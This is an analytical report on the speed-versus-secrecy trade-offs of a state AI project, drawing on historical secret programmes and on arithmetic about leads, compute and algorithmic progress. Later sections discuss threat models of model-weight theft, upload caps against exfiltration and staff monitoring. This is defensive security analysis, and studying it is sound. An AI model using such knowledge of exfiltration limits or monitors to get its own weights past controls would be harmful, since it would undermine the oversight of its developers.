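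Williams compares Celera's genes with genes that had always been public. This comparison doesn't show whether the world would have been better off without Celera, since some genes might have been sequenced later if the company had not hurried the public project. In a 2019 study, Bhaven Sampat and Williams found no detectable effect of gene patents on follow-on research. A patent must describe the invention publicly, whereas Celera controlled access to its data, so access may matter more to later researchers than ownership does.

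The genome project could publish its data every day without undermining its aim, which was to make the genome available to everyone. It kept pace with Celera, a competitor that could read all its data, but it would have succeeded even if Celera had finished first and given the genome away. A state AI project that wanted to stay ahead would need to worry more about what its rivals learned.

### A spy plane in eight months

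The CIA kept its U-2 spy plane at least as secret as GCHQ kept non-secret encryption, and Lockheed's engineers had the first aircraft ready in under eight months, between 29 November 1954 and 25 July 1955. The U-2 first flew over the Soviet Union in July 1956 and immediately became the most important source of American intelligence on the country, according to the agency's own history, *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992).

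Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, Lockheed's chief designer, assigned only about 50 engineers to the project, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *That New Black Magic*. The project's organisation chart, which the CIA has since declassified, shows just 25 people at its headquarters. Johnson put his engineers within 50 feet of the assembly line. When the mechanics had a problem, the engineers gathered them around the drawing tables, agreed on a solution and pencilled it on the plans. They could usually correct a design in hours, while a more formal organisation would have taken days or weeks.

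Richard Bissell, an assistant to the CIA's director, ran the programme with its own finance, contracting and security staff, so he rarely had to wait for other departments. The law let the director spend money without the usual vouchers. *The Secret History of the U-2 — and Area 51* (Richelson, 2013) describes how Bissell posted a cheque for $1.25 million to Johnson's home in February 1955, before the formal contract was signed. The contract was for 20 aircraft at $22.5 million, and Lockheed delivered them for just under $19 million, including its profit.

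Security officers still had to keep many contracts untraceable to the CIA, which Pedlow and Welzenbach call time-consuming and costly. Johnson once ordered altimeters that worked up to 80,000 feet from a company whose instruments only went up to 45,000. Security staff quickly briefed a few of its managers and invented a cover story about experimental rocket planes.

Officials chose to develop the camera without secrecy. James Baker, a Harvard astronomer, was designing lenses for the CIA, the air force and the Smithsonian Institution at the same time. Herbert Miller, the project's executive officer, told him to do the CIA work openly and leave the documents unclassified, because special precautions would slow him down and attract attention. This worked because a lens design did not reveal which aircraft would carry it. In an AI project, general software tools might also be safe to develop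 openly, but a new training method would be valuable to a rival even if nobody knew who had invented it.

The engineers built the U-2 quickly because they could all see the parts of the project they needed. Secrecy did more harm once the aircraft was flying. The CIA created a separate compartment for its photographs, and the access rules often limited how far the agency's own analysts could use them.

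The U-2's main American rival was the Bell X-16, an air force project that was also secret. The X-16's prototype was due no earlier than spring 1956, and the air force dropped the project after the U-2 began to fly. Neither side could learn much from public sources, so the contest provides little evidence about whether secrecy is a handicap against an open competitor. But it suggests that a small team with quick access to money can beat a larger, similarly secretive bureaucracy.

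Johnson also saved time by accepting risks and borrowing from others. The U-2 used engines diverted from air force production, and its first cameras were modified versions of an existing model. To save weight, he left out an ejection seat and fastened the tail with only three bolts. Three fatal crashes followed in 1956. The same agency, company and designer later built a successor, the A-12, under similar secrecy. The CIA got approval to buy it in January 1960 but did not fly its first mission until May 1967. A small, secretive team was evidently not enough to finish a much harder project quickly. The aircraft flew at three times the speed of sound, which required new materials and manufacturing methods, and presidents hesitated to use it. It saw little service before the CIA retired it in 1968, by which time the air force had a similar aircraft.

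### Twelve failures before a photograph

Bissell also helped run CORONA, the first American programme to photograph the Soviet Union from space. President Eisenhower approved it in February 1958. The satellites dropped their film back to earth in capsules, which aircraft tried to catch in mid-air. Nobody could hide the launches, so the air force announced a scientific programme called Discoverer and kept its real purpose secret.

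The first 12 Discoverer launches failed. Some rockets did not reach orbit, film broke in the vacuum of space, and capsules came down in the wrong place or disappeared. Time reported in 1960 that the programme would cost $100 million that year and that each failure brought it more critics. In August the 13th satellite, which carried no camera, returned a capsule safely. A week later the 14th returned film that covered more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined.

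From its first launch, in February 1959, until its first success, the programme made an attempt about every six weeks. It could do so because the few people who knew its purpose were willing to keep paying. If each launch had a one in five chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 67 per cent after five attempts and 95 per cent after 13. The actual odds improved as engineers fixed each fault.

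Secrecy probably helped CORONA survive, because critics could not judge whether spy photographs were worth the expense. It would have protected a hopeless programme just as well. Secrecy could also keep an AI project going through a series of expensive failed training runs, and outsiders could not tell whether its leaders were right to persist.

CORONA also had competitors. The air force programme it had split from, later called SAMOS, was meant to develop film in orbit and transmit the pictures by radio, but it produced little of value. The Soviet Union had no working photographic satellite until 1962, and its programme was secret too. CORONA, like the U-2, therefore never had to race an organisation that shared its research openly.

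### False names in Shenzhen

China has a secret state programme to build extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use ultraviolet light to print the tiny circuits on the most advanced chips, including those that run AI. The only commercial maker of these machines is ASML, a private Dutch company that sells them around the world. Since 2018 the American government has pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling them to China. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that Chinese engineers had completed a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen early that year. It was generating EUV light but had not made a working chip.

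The electronics company Huawei coordinates the wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes. A veteran ASML engineer who joined it received a large signing bonus and an identity card with a false name. Inside he recognised former colleagues who were also using false names, and he had to call them by those names at work. Staff on Huawei's chip teams often sleep on site during the working week, and people with the most sensitive jobs have limited access to their phones. One source told Reuters that Huawei's teams "don't know what the other teams work on."

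China's government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. China would then have gone from prototype to working chips in three to five years, while ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype, in 2001, to commercial chips. This comparison makes the Chinese project look more impressive than it is, because its engineers are copying a machine that already works. They buy parts from older ASML equipment on the second-hand market, and the sources said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without ASML's former staff.

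Many of those recruits had recently retired, so ASML had less control over them. European privacy laws also limit how far ASML can track former employees. According to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), one prominent China watcher suggested that the prototype was a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. The secret state programme gained knowledge by hiring people from its private rival, and a private AI lab might gain knowledge from a state project in the same way.

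It is hard to tell how much the secrecy slows the engineers. Their worst known problem is a shortage of precise mirrors, which the German company Zeiss makes for ASML, and better communication between teams would not solve it. Some duplication may be deliberate. Asia Times cites Chinese media reports that two groups are developing light sources in parallel. The isolation could do more harm later, when thousands of parts have to work together and engineers on one part need to know why another team changed its design.

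The project has not kept everything secret. A team led by Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology, filed eight patent applications in 18 months, and several people described the laboratory to reporters despite the false names. The precautions may still have concealed the technical details, and they kept the prototype out of the news for most of a year, during which the project could continue buying restricted parts.

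### Why some were fast

| Programme | People inside | How freely they talked | What rivals could learn from outsiders | Who came first, and who used the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCHQ's encryption | Three inventors and a few colleagues | Freely in that group | Everything in the open literature | GCHQ was first; outsiders put it to use |
| Celera's genome | A few hundred | Freely inside the company | Help from scientists worldwide | A near tie; most scientists used the public version |
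| U-2 | About 50 engineers and 25 at headquarters | Freely among the engineers | Little, as the rival was secret too | The CIA, on both counts |
| CORONA | A small government staff and several contractors | Freely among those in the secret | Little, as the rivals were secret too | The CIA and the air force, on both counts |
| China's EUV machine | Thousands | Teams kept apart | ASML works with suppliers and customers worldwide | ASML, on both counts so far |

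The fast programmes separated a small group from outsiders but put few barriers between its members. Johnson could put almost all of his fifty engineers in one building. That would be impossible with thousands of people, so the Chinese project has to choose between letting a great many people know its secrets and dividing its staff into groups that each know only some of them.

But a small, talkative group was not enough. GCHQ had one, and it did little with its discovery because nobody there urgently needed it. The U-2 and CORONA had a president who wanted photographs of Soviet bombers and missiles, and Bissell could decide most things himself. Both projects could also be judged clearly by whether their cameras brought back usable pictures. People outside GCHQ had to imagine what public-key cryptography was for, and many of its uses appeared only when others started building computer networks.

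The type of competitor also mattered. A rival to the U-2 needed an aircraft factory, jet engines and permission to fly over the Soviet Union, while Diffie and Hellman needed little more than time to think to catch up with GCHQ. A private lab could both rediscover a state AI project's ideas and act on them. The project would be hardest to catch where it could use far more computing power than anyone else, and easiest where a rival needed only a good idea.

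Training one large model is fairly similar to building the U-2 if the plan is already settled. A small, cleared team with plenty of chips and a leader who can approve exceptions might do it as quickly as a private lab. Deciding what to train next is more like the problem that Ellis passed around GCHQ for four years. A private lab with more people to ask would have the advantage there. A frontier AI project has to do both, and it would need many more than 50 people.

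### The failures that stay secret

These programmes are a poor sample for judging how often secret work succeeds, because governments like to declassify their successes and historians like to write about them. A secret programme that fails may leave no record except a line in a classified budget.

Suppose a government runs 100 secret programmes, of which 30 succeed. The public eventually learns about 90 per cent of the successes but only 20 per cent of the failures. The public would know of 27 successes and 14 failures, and would conclude that about two thirds of secret programmes succeed, more than twice the true rate. The numbers are invented, but the public record would overstate the success rate whenever successes become public more often than failures.

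Some failures do become public, often because they are too expensive to hide. In the 1980s the US Navy developed a carrier-based stealth bomber under heavy secrecy. The defence secretary cancelled it in January 1991, after long delays and billions of dollars in spending, before any aircraft had flown. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from a lawsuit between the government and the contractors that lasted until 2014. A cheaper failure, or one whose contractors had no reason to sue, would have been much easier to forget.

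The bias can also make secrecy look worse than it is. GCHQ's work became famous because other people rediscovered it and made it important. If the agency made another discovery that nobody outside has matched, it would have good reason to keep it secret, and the case would be missing from any list like this one. So GCHQ's experience shows that outsiders can overtake a secret programme without stealing anything, but not how often they do.

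## How much slower could a state project go and still keep up?

A state AI project that began well ahead of the private labs could work for years under security rules that slowed its research before the labs caught up. One that began level with them would start falling behind immediately unless it had more chips or better ideas. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how long each advantage would last, but nobody has measured the slowdown, and estimates of the other quantities vary widely.

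### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a state project would match a private lab's speed, but security rules slow it by a fraction *s*. Each year the lab makes one year's progress and the state project makes 1 − *s* years' progress, so the state project's lead shrinks by *s* years. A lead of *L* years therefore lasts *L*/*s* years. With a 20 per cent slowdown, a six-month lead would last 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 years.

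| Lead at the start | 10% slowdown | 20% slowdown | 50% slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 15 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| 12 months | 10 years | 5 years | 2 years |

Aschenbrenner's preferred trade-off, in which America keeps its secrets and 90 per cent of its research speed, belongs in the 10 per cent column. The hypothetical researcher who finishes ten experiments a year in a compartmented project, instead of 20 in an open lab, belongs in the 50 per cent column. A six-month lead would last between one and five years, depending on which guess is closer.

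It's also unclear how big a lead a government could expect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A government that absorbed the leading lab would start with a lead of that size. A new parallel project would probably start behind.

Officials would have trouble even measuring the lead. One possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist published his company's loss curves in November 2026, and his counterpart at Anthropic responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). A secret project could compare itself with these curves without revealing anything. But pretraining loss leaves out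 reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so two projects with the same loss could be months apart in what their models can do.

### Making up the difference with chips

A government could compensate for slower research by buying more computing power. Let *g* be the factor by which better algorithms improve efficiency each year, so that if *g* is 6, a lab can train an equally good model next year with a sixth of the compute. Let *s* be the fraction by which the state project's research is slower. After *t* years, the private lab's algorithms are *g*^*t* times as efficient as at the start, and the state project's are *g*^((1 − *s*)*t*) times as efficient. The private lab's algorithms are then *g*^(*st*) times as efficient as the state project's.

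If *g* is 6 and the slowdown is 20 per cent, the gap after one year is 6^0.2, or about 1.43. A state project that started level with the lab would then need 43 per cent more compute to train an equally good model. The gap grows by the same factor each year, so the project would need about twice as much compute as the lab after two years and almost three times as much after three.

A threefold advantage in compute would therefore last about three years at a 20 per cent slowdown and 1.2 years at 50 per cent. In general, an advantage of *C* lasts ln *C*/(*s* ln *g*) years. OpenAI spent $7 billion on compute in 2024, and a lab with that budget would pay about $3 billion for an extra 43 per cent. That is 30 times the highest estimate for the secure offices, so the slowdown could easily cost more than the security measures that cause it.

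To keep its threefold advantage for three years, the government would also have to expand its data centres as fast as the private lab does. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a lab with a third of the project's compute would catch up in about eight months if the project stopped expanding.

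### How fast do algorithms improve?

The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts results from many tests on one scale. As a check, its researchers looked for models that matched an earlier model's abilities with less training compute. They found savings from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold a year, but they had few examples and considered the method quite unreliable.

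Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given level of AI performance falls, and arrived at about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The most heavily weighted estimate, 3.2-fold, is for the compute needed to run a model that achieves a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after adjusting for better hardware. The other three are for training compute. Existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude, and Tadepalli considers better measurements the most valuable step towards knowing whether AI research could become self-accelerating.

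A small experiment by Patel and Han (2026), *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, gives an even lower figure of about 1.9-fold a year. They trained small models with public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over those six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it a further 3.7 times as efficient. The experiment leaves out anything the labs kept secret, so its figure is more of a floor than an estimate of the labs' own progress.

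The highest figures are rumours of tenfold gains each year. Davidson (2026) mentions them in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* and guesses how companies calculate them. If a company trained a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations and estimated that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to do as well, it would report a gain of a little over threefold. Part of that gain may come only from training a larger model, since many techniques help large models more than small ones.

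| Yearly gain in efficiency | Extra compute needed after one year, at 20% and 50% slowdown | How long a threefold compute advantage lasts, at 20% and 50% slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 20% and 58% | 6.0 years and 2.4 years |
| 6-fold | 43% and 145% | 3.1 years and 1.2 years |
| 10-fold | 58% and 216% | 2.4 years and 1.0 year |

The project loses the same number of months in every row, but those months are harder to make up when algorithms improve quickly. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities, which suggests that a government can't rely on chips alone. He also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, partly because researchers need it to test their ideas. A state project with spare chips could run more experiments at once, which would reduce the slowdown as well as offset it.

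A single value of *g* also hides large differences between projects. One earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient over a decade, or about 2.7-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates that the gain for very small training runs could be as little as 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year. In Davidson's invented example, a technique makes a modest run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A state project with more compute than its rivals would therefore gain more from the same technique.

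Progress also comes in jumps. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch to the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale. A compartmented project might keep pace for years and then lose most of its lead by adopting one such idea late.

### When AI does the research

The arithmetic so far assumes that the private lab's research speed stays the same, which was no longer a safe assumption by late 2026. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

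The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other labs' models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also suggests a faster pace. The company estimates that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February.

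If better AI speeds up research, a lead can grow by itself. Suppose each year's worth of progress doubles a project's research speed. Without security rules, a state project six months ahead would then work about 1.41 times as fast as the private lab. Rules that slowed it by 20 per cent would reduce this to 1.13 times, so its lead would still grow. If AI did not speed up research, the same slowdown would erase the lead in two and a half years.

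The project can keep a six-month lead over the lab if its slowdown is below 29 per cent, and a three-month lead if it is below 16 per cent. With a six-month lead and a 50 per cent slowdown, it would work 0.71 times as fast as the lab, which would overtake it in about ten months. If the two start level, any slowdown would put the project behind. If the project were 20 per cent slower, the lab would be more than six months ahead after a year, measured at today's pace, compared with 2.4 months if research speeds stayed constant.

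Nobody knows whether research will accelerate like this for long. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Tadepalli is less sure, and uses a model in which AI must learn to do a growing share of research tasks and do each of them with less and less compute. If AI can't do some tasks, the people doing them hold everything up. If it becomes more capable but no more efficient, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more work. Both kinds of progress were fast enough for self-sustaining acceleration in 49 per cent of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that share as a probability.

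The 29 per cent threshold also assumes that the state project's AI helps its researchers as much as the lab's AI helps theirs. Compartments could make it less helpful, because an AI assistant that is allowed to read only one compartment's files can't combine results from several. Giving it access to every compartment would let it combine them, but would also make it the project's most valuable target for an insider.

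### Lost staff and borrowed ideas

The slowdown could grow as frustrated researchers leave. If it starts at 20 per cent and rises steadily by ten percentage points a year, a six-month lead would last about 21 months, rather than the 30 months at a constant 20 per cent. The lead would disappear sooner if those researchers joined the private rival and sped up its work.

A state project could offset some of its slowdown by using the private lab's ideas. If everything the lab discovered became public within nine months, the project could never be more than nine months behind on ideas, however slow its own research was. This helps a follower much more than a leader, because a project that is already ahead finds little new in its rival's old papers. Access to the lab's ideas could make a modest slowdown tolerable for a government that wanted a strong model of its own but did not need the world's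 best.

But labs are unlikely to publish that much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." A state project, as one of those developers, could buy access to the finished model, but it would have to work out for itself how Anthropic had trained it, or hire someone who knew.

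### What a spy can steal elsewhere

A government might accept a slower project to keep its work from foreign spies. However, security rules protect only what the spies can't get from someone with weaker security. If a private lab has an equally good model, a foreign intelligence service can steal that one instead, and the state project's air gap will have slowed its research by months while keeping little from the spies.

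If the state project is six months ahead of the lab and keeps its work secret, foreign spies can steal only what the lab has, so secrecy keeps them about six months behind the project. The slowdown then shrinks the project's lead over the lab, which makes secrecy less valuable. In the table, the project starts six months ahead, research speeds are constant, and foreign spies can immediately copy anything held by the lab or by an unprotected project.

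| Security rules | Lead over the private lab after a year | Lead over the foreign thief after a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | None |
| Good, with a 20% slowdown | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| Good, with a 50% slowdown | None | None |

Under the moderate rules, the project gives up some of its lead over a domestic company to gain a lead over a foreign government, which many officials would accept. Under the strictest rules, it has no lead over either. Real spies are slower and less successful than the ones in the table, so an unprotected project would keep some of its lead over the foreign government.

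Adding a secure project also does little to reduce the chance that some advanced model gets stolen. Suppose four projects are equally advanced, and a foreign service has a 30 per cent chance each year of stealing the best model from each of them. Its chance of getting at least one in a year is 76 per cent. If one of the four were a state project with perfect security, the chance would fall only to 66 per cent.

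Some protection is valuable even when a private lab's AI is as capable as the state's. Thiergart argues that sabotage is one reason. The state project may also hold secrets that no company has, such as intelligence reports in its training data or new ways to break an enemy's codes. A foreign army that expected to face the state's model would also learn more from that model's weights than from those of an equally capable one, because the army could use them to search for the particular inputs that confuse the state's model.

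These exceptions suggest protecting particular files, people and machines more strictly than ordinary research. They give much less reason to stop a project's engineers from discussing training methods that a private lab already uses.

### One project or several

If the private labs are the weak link, a government could merge them. In a rough note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, discusses merging all the Western projects or closing all but the leader. Either way, the remaining project would have only foreign rivals.

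A merged project could pool the companies' chips, so a merger of three equal labs would have three times the compute of each. Tripling compute is equivalent to about seven months of algorithmic progress at *g* = 6, or about 14 months at *g* = 2.5. A 20 per cent slowdown loses 2.4 months of progress a year, so the extra compute could offset the slowdown from strict security for some time.

Forethought expects other effects to work against this. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and having fewer projects could reduce innovation. China might respond by merging its own labs, perhaps more efficiently than the US, or by trying to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Forethought thinks no one can yet tell whether the American lead would grow or shrink.

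Its analysis of security is similarly balanced. A single project would have fewer separate security systems that could fail, more money and more government help. It would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. Some weak points multiply with the number of people and buildings rather than organisations, so a merged project much bigger than the labs it replaced could have more of them. The government could also require strong security from several companies instead of merging them.

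Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the resources to keep trying and would have a stronger motive. It tentatively concludes that centralisation is probably harmful, though mostly because it would concentrate so much power in one organisation. It also says that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

One critic of the note replied that several projects would be only as secure as the worst of them, and that every additional project brings more people who might talk or take a bribe. Forethought answered that the government could impose high standards on everyone, but this depends on whether officials could enforce them at the least careful company. The four-project example supports the critic if enforcement is patchy, but it supports Forethought if security improves everywhere, because cutting each project's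 risk from 30 to 10 per cent would reduce the chance of at least one theft from 76 to 34 per cent.

Another critic objected to comparing one project with several on the same date. Most of the dangers depend on how capable the AI is, so it is fairer to compare the projects when each reaches a given level of capability. If pooled chips made the merged project faster, it would reach that level sooner and have less time to build its defences, so its security would be somewhat weaker even if the rules stayed the same.

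Others doubted that pooled chips would make a state project faster at all. One pointed out that teams with identical computers can progress at very different rates, because speed depends on thousands of small decisions. Another thought a merger would slow progress enormously and cited nuclear fusion. Fusion had many competing projects in the 1960s and advanced much more slowly once funding was concentrated on one design. A third replied that fusion had lacked the right magnets and materials, and that funding was more likely concentrated because fusion was difficult than the reverse. The fusion example is too uncertain to support a figure for the slowdown, though it fits Thierer's argument that a state monopoly would try too few approaches.

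A parallel state project would have neither of the merger's main advantages. It would not pool chips, and it would add another target for spies while leaving the private labs as exposed as before.

### What AI 2027 expected

The AI Futures Project tried to forecast how security and speed would interact. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival. A supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), explains the scenario's assumptions about theft.

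Dean assumed that American companies would be about six months ahead of China and would reach security level 3 for their model weights during 2026. In the scenario, China steals OpenBrain's best model in early 2027, and the American government steps in. Getting from level 3 to level 5 then takes about 12 months, even as a top government priority. That is at least twice the three to six months the SL5 Task Force wants labs to prepare for, and twice the six-month lead that the security is meant to protect.

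The forecast treats algorithmic secrets as harder to protect than weights. Dean counts a theft as successful if the thief gets one kilobyte of the most important recent findings in a month, compared with two terabytes for the weights. He calls the difference about a millionfold, but his figures give a factor of two billion. A $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might have been enough in 2025. He expected about 2,000 employees to have broad access to the secrets through 2026, and up to 1 per cent of them, or about 20 people, to be compromised.

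OpenBrain then cuts that access to 200 employees and later to 100, without falling behind. Dean thinks this works because AI has taken over much of the research, so the company needs fewer people who know everything. On this view, compartments slow research only temporarily, and a state project should wait to impose the strictest ones until AI does most of the work. But the human researchers would then have the least contact with one another just as they were handing work over to AI systems that need close supervision.

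By December 2026, some of the forecast had come true. Outside assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3, close to what Dean expected, and estimates of the American lead ranged from 90 days to a year. His scenario has China starting to merge its AI companies around the middle of 2026, but no government has announced such a project. The theft is set in early 2027, so it is too early to judge that part.

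The American government acted on secrecy sooner than in the scenario, asking the labs to pause work on code-breaking because it feared a theft. In Dean's account, the theft comes first. AI research has also moved faster than expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that the doubling METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. If both comparisons hold, the period in which a stolen model could speed up a rival's research has arrived before level 5 security and at about the time level 3 was due.

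### Six weeks for security

Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the protection of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

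Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. He would be right if the company had done nothing else in that time, since six weeks is 11.5 per cent of a year and half of a three-month lead, but Anthropic's research continued. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, by the AI Futures Project's modelling, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, less than 1 per cent of a year. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

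Amodei counted how late the training run would start, while the AI Futures Project estimated how late powerful AI would arrive. During the wait, researchers can improve the recipe and use the free chips for other experiments, so the run may produce a better model once it starts. A state project could probably install new locks or move to a safer data centre between training runs with a similarly small delay to powerful AI. Compartments, by contrast, slow the research that goes on during the wait.

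Some readers doubted that the six-week pretraining pause would slow Anthropic at all. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), which shared the announcement, one person asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so obviously deceptive that an employee would probably expose it. A third noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. That could slow its progress more than the six-week delay, since those researchers would no longer be looking for better algorithms.

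Amodei also announced an experiment that is closer to the daily routine of a secure project. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. Lifland reports that if this continued as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests for legislation, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

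A state project would probably have its own waiting period, because security staff would want to examine each new model before letting it work in the compartments. If that took 60 to 90 days and private labs did not wait, the examinations alone could use up most of a six-month lead before AI could do nearly all white-collar work. These estimates are very uncertain, and they assume that staff would examine every small improvement to a model. Examining only the largest upgrades would cause less delay.

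According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei thinks the United States has time for some delay. He argues that its advantage over China is large enough for reasonable precautions and that it has other ways to restrain China, such as controls on chip exports. Lifland agrees that waiting periods help but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. A lead of 6 to 12 months could allow inspections, better locks and a modest slowdown, but not several years of caution unless China slowed down too.

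## Which arrangements give the most security for the least delay?

Following every rule on the level 5 list would probably delay a state AI project too much, so its managers would want the rules that prevent the most theft for each week of lost research. The government would also have to decide what to do about the private labs, whose models a spy could steal instead.

### Guarding one project

| Design | What it protects best | What it slows | Who must consent |
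|---|---|---|---|
| A guarded campus with free talk inside | Everything, against outsiders | Hiring | Staff and their families, who have to live there |
| Secrecy for a short list of insights | A few valuable ideas | Work that touches the list | The researchers who know those ideas |
| Strict limits on copying weights, looser rules for people | Trained models | Moving large files | Almost nobody |
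| Monitoring in place of walls | Files and accounts | Little, apart from false alarms | Everyone who is watched |

The campus follows the Los Alamos pattern of a strict perimeter with open discussion inside it. Compartments put fewer "eyeballs" on each problem, as former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. But with open discussion, a spy who passes the vetting can learn almost anything by attending the talks. A smaller campus would have fewer potential spies, but a frontier project needs hundreds of people.

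The American government may soon try the short list in one field, cryptography. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA has sent AI companies proposed rules for code-breaking research. The rules might require clearances for sensitive work and limit how far customers can use commercial models to look for flaws in encryption. Researchers in other fields could carry on as before.

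Cryptography is unusually easy to put on a list of restricted research, because officials know in advance that a new way to break a widely used code would be dangerous. Few people can tell so early which training method will matter. Suppose a project develops 200 techniques in a year, and ten turn out to be important. If its managers list 20 techniques, including six of the important ones, they restrict only a tenth of the total but leave four important techniques open to everyone on the staff.

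Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that an organisation can rely on protecting a few "crown jewels", since the most valuable insights are often the easiest to pass on. A list of these would also show a spy what to look for. It would tend to grow, because an official would get the blame for leaving off an idea that later leaked, but might never hear about the delays caused by adding one unnecessarily.

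Limits on copying weights slow researchers much less. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes capping the total data that can leave the machines running a model. A company must set the cap high enough to serve its customers. Redwood, which studies how to control AI systems, predicts that the lifetime output of a lab's most powerful model will probably be no more than a few orders of magnitude larger than the model itself. Even if a strict cap proved impractical, a thief would still need to control a substantial fraction of the outgoing traffic to steal the weights.

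A state project without customers could set a far lower cap on outgoing data. If each of its 1,000 staff could send out one megabyte a day, enough for a couple of novels, the total would be one gigabyte a day. A thief who controlled every employee's allowance would need 2,000 days to extract a two-terabyte model, or 500 days if they first compressed it to a quarter of its size. By then the project would have trained a better model. The project would also have to keep portable drives away from the machines.

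The cap would let short insights through. But securing the weights also protects a few insights, because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind a model, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. Of the four designs, this one probably prevents the most harm for the least delay, and a project could combine it with any of the others.

If a project monitored staff instead of restricting their access, they could open most files while software recorded what they did and flagged anything unusual. Suppose one of 1,000 employees is a thief, and that in a year the software flags 95 per cent of thieves and 2 per cent of honest staff. The security team would then investigate about 20 innocent people and, most likely, the thief. That is manageable if the investigators are discreet and don't suspend everyone they look into.

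Monitoring protects weights better than ideas, because an employee who has read a short document can remember what it said. Staff may object that gathering evidence of a dangerous model would trigger the same alarms as theft. A project that watches its staff closely therefore needs a safe way for them to raise concerns.

### An emergency stop and a way to object

Few published plans describe how such a project would work internally. Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and wrote a plan for a single project under direct US government control, but took no position on whether the government should create it. The plan calls for air-gapped data centres for major training runs, considerable investment in protecting the weights, and a response prepared in case another state steals them.

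Under the proposal, each line of safety research would have its own team, but the teams would meet regularly to discuss their results. Safety, compliance and risk-monitoring staff might meet every week. The proposal does not set out a scheme of compartments, and is closer to a guarded campus than to sealed groups.

Outside the core project, a team at one of the Energy Department's national laboratories would develop ways to check whether countries were obeying an agreement to limit AI. Its members could collaborate with foreign researchers, and they could have less stringent clearances because their work would reveal little about the most powerful models. Moving less sensitive work out of the core project would shorten the queue for full clearances.

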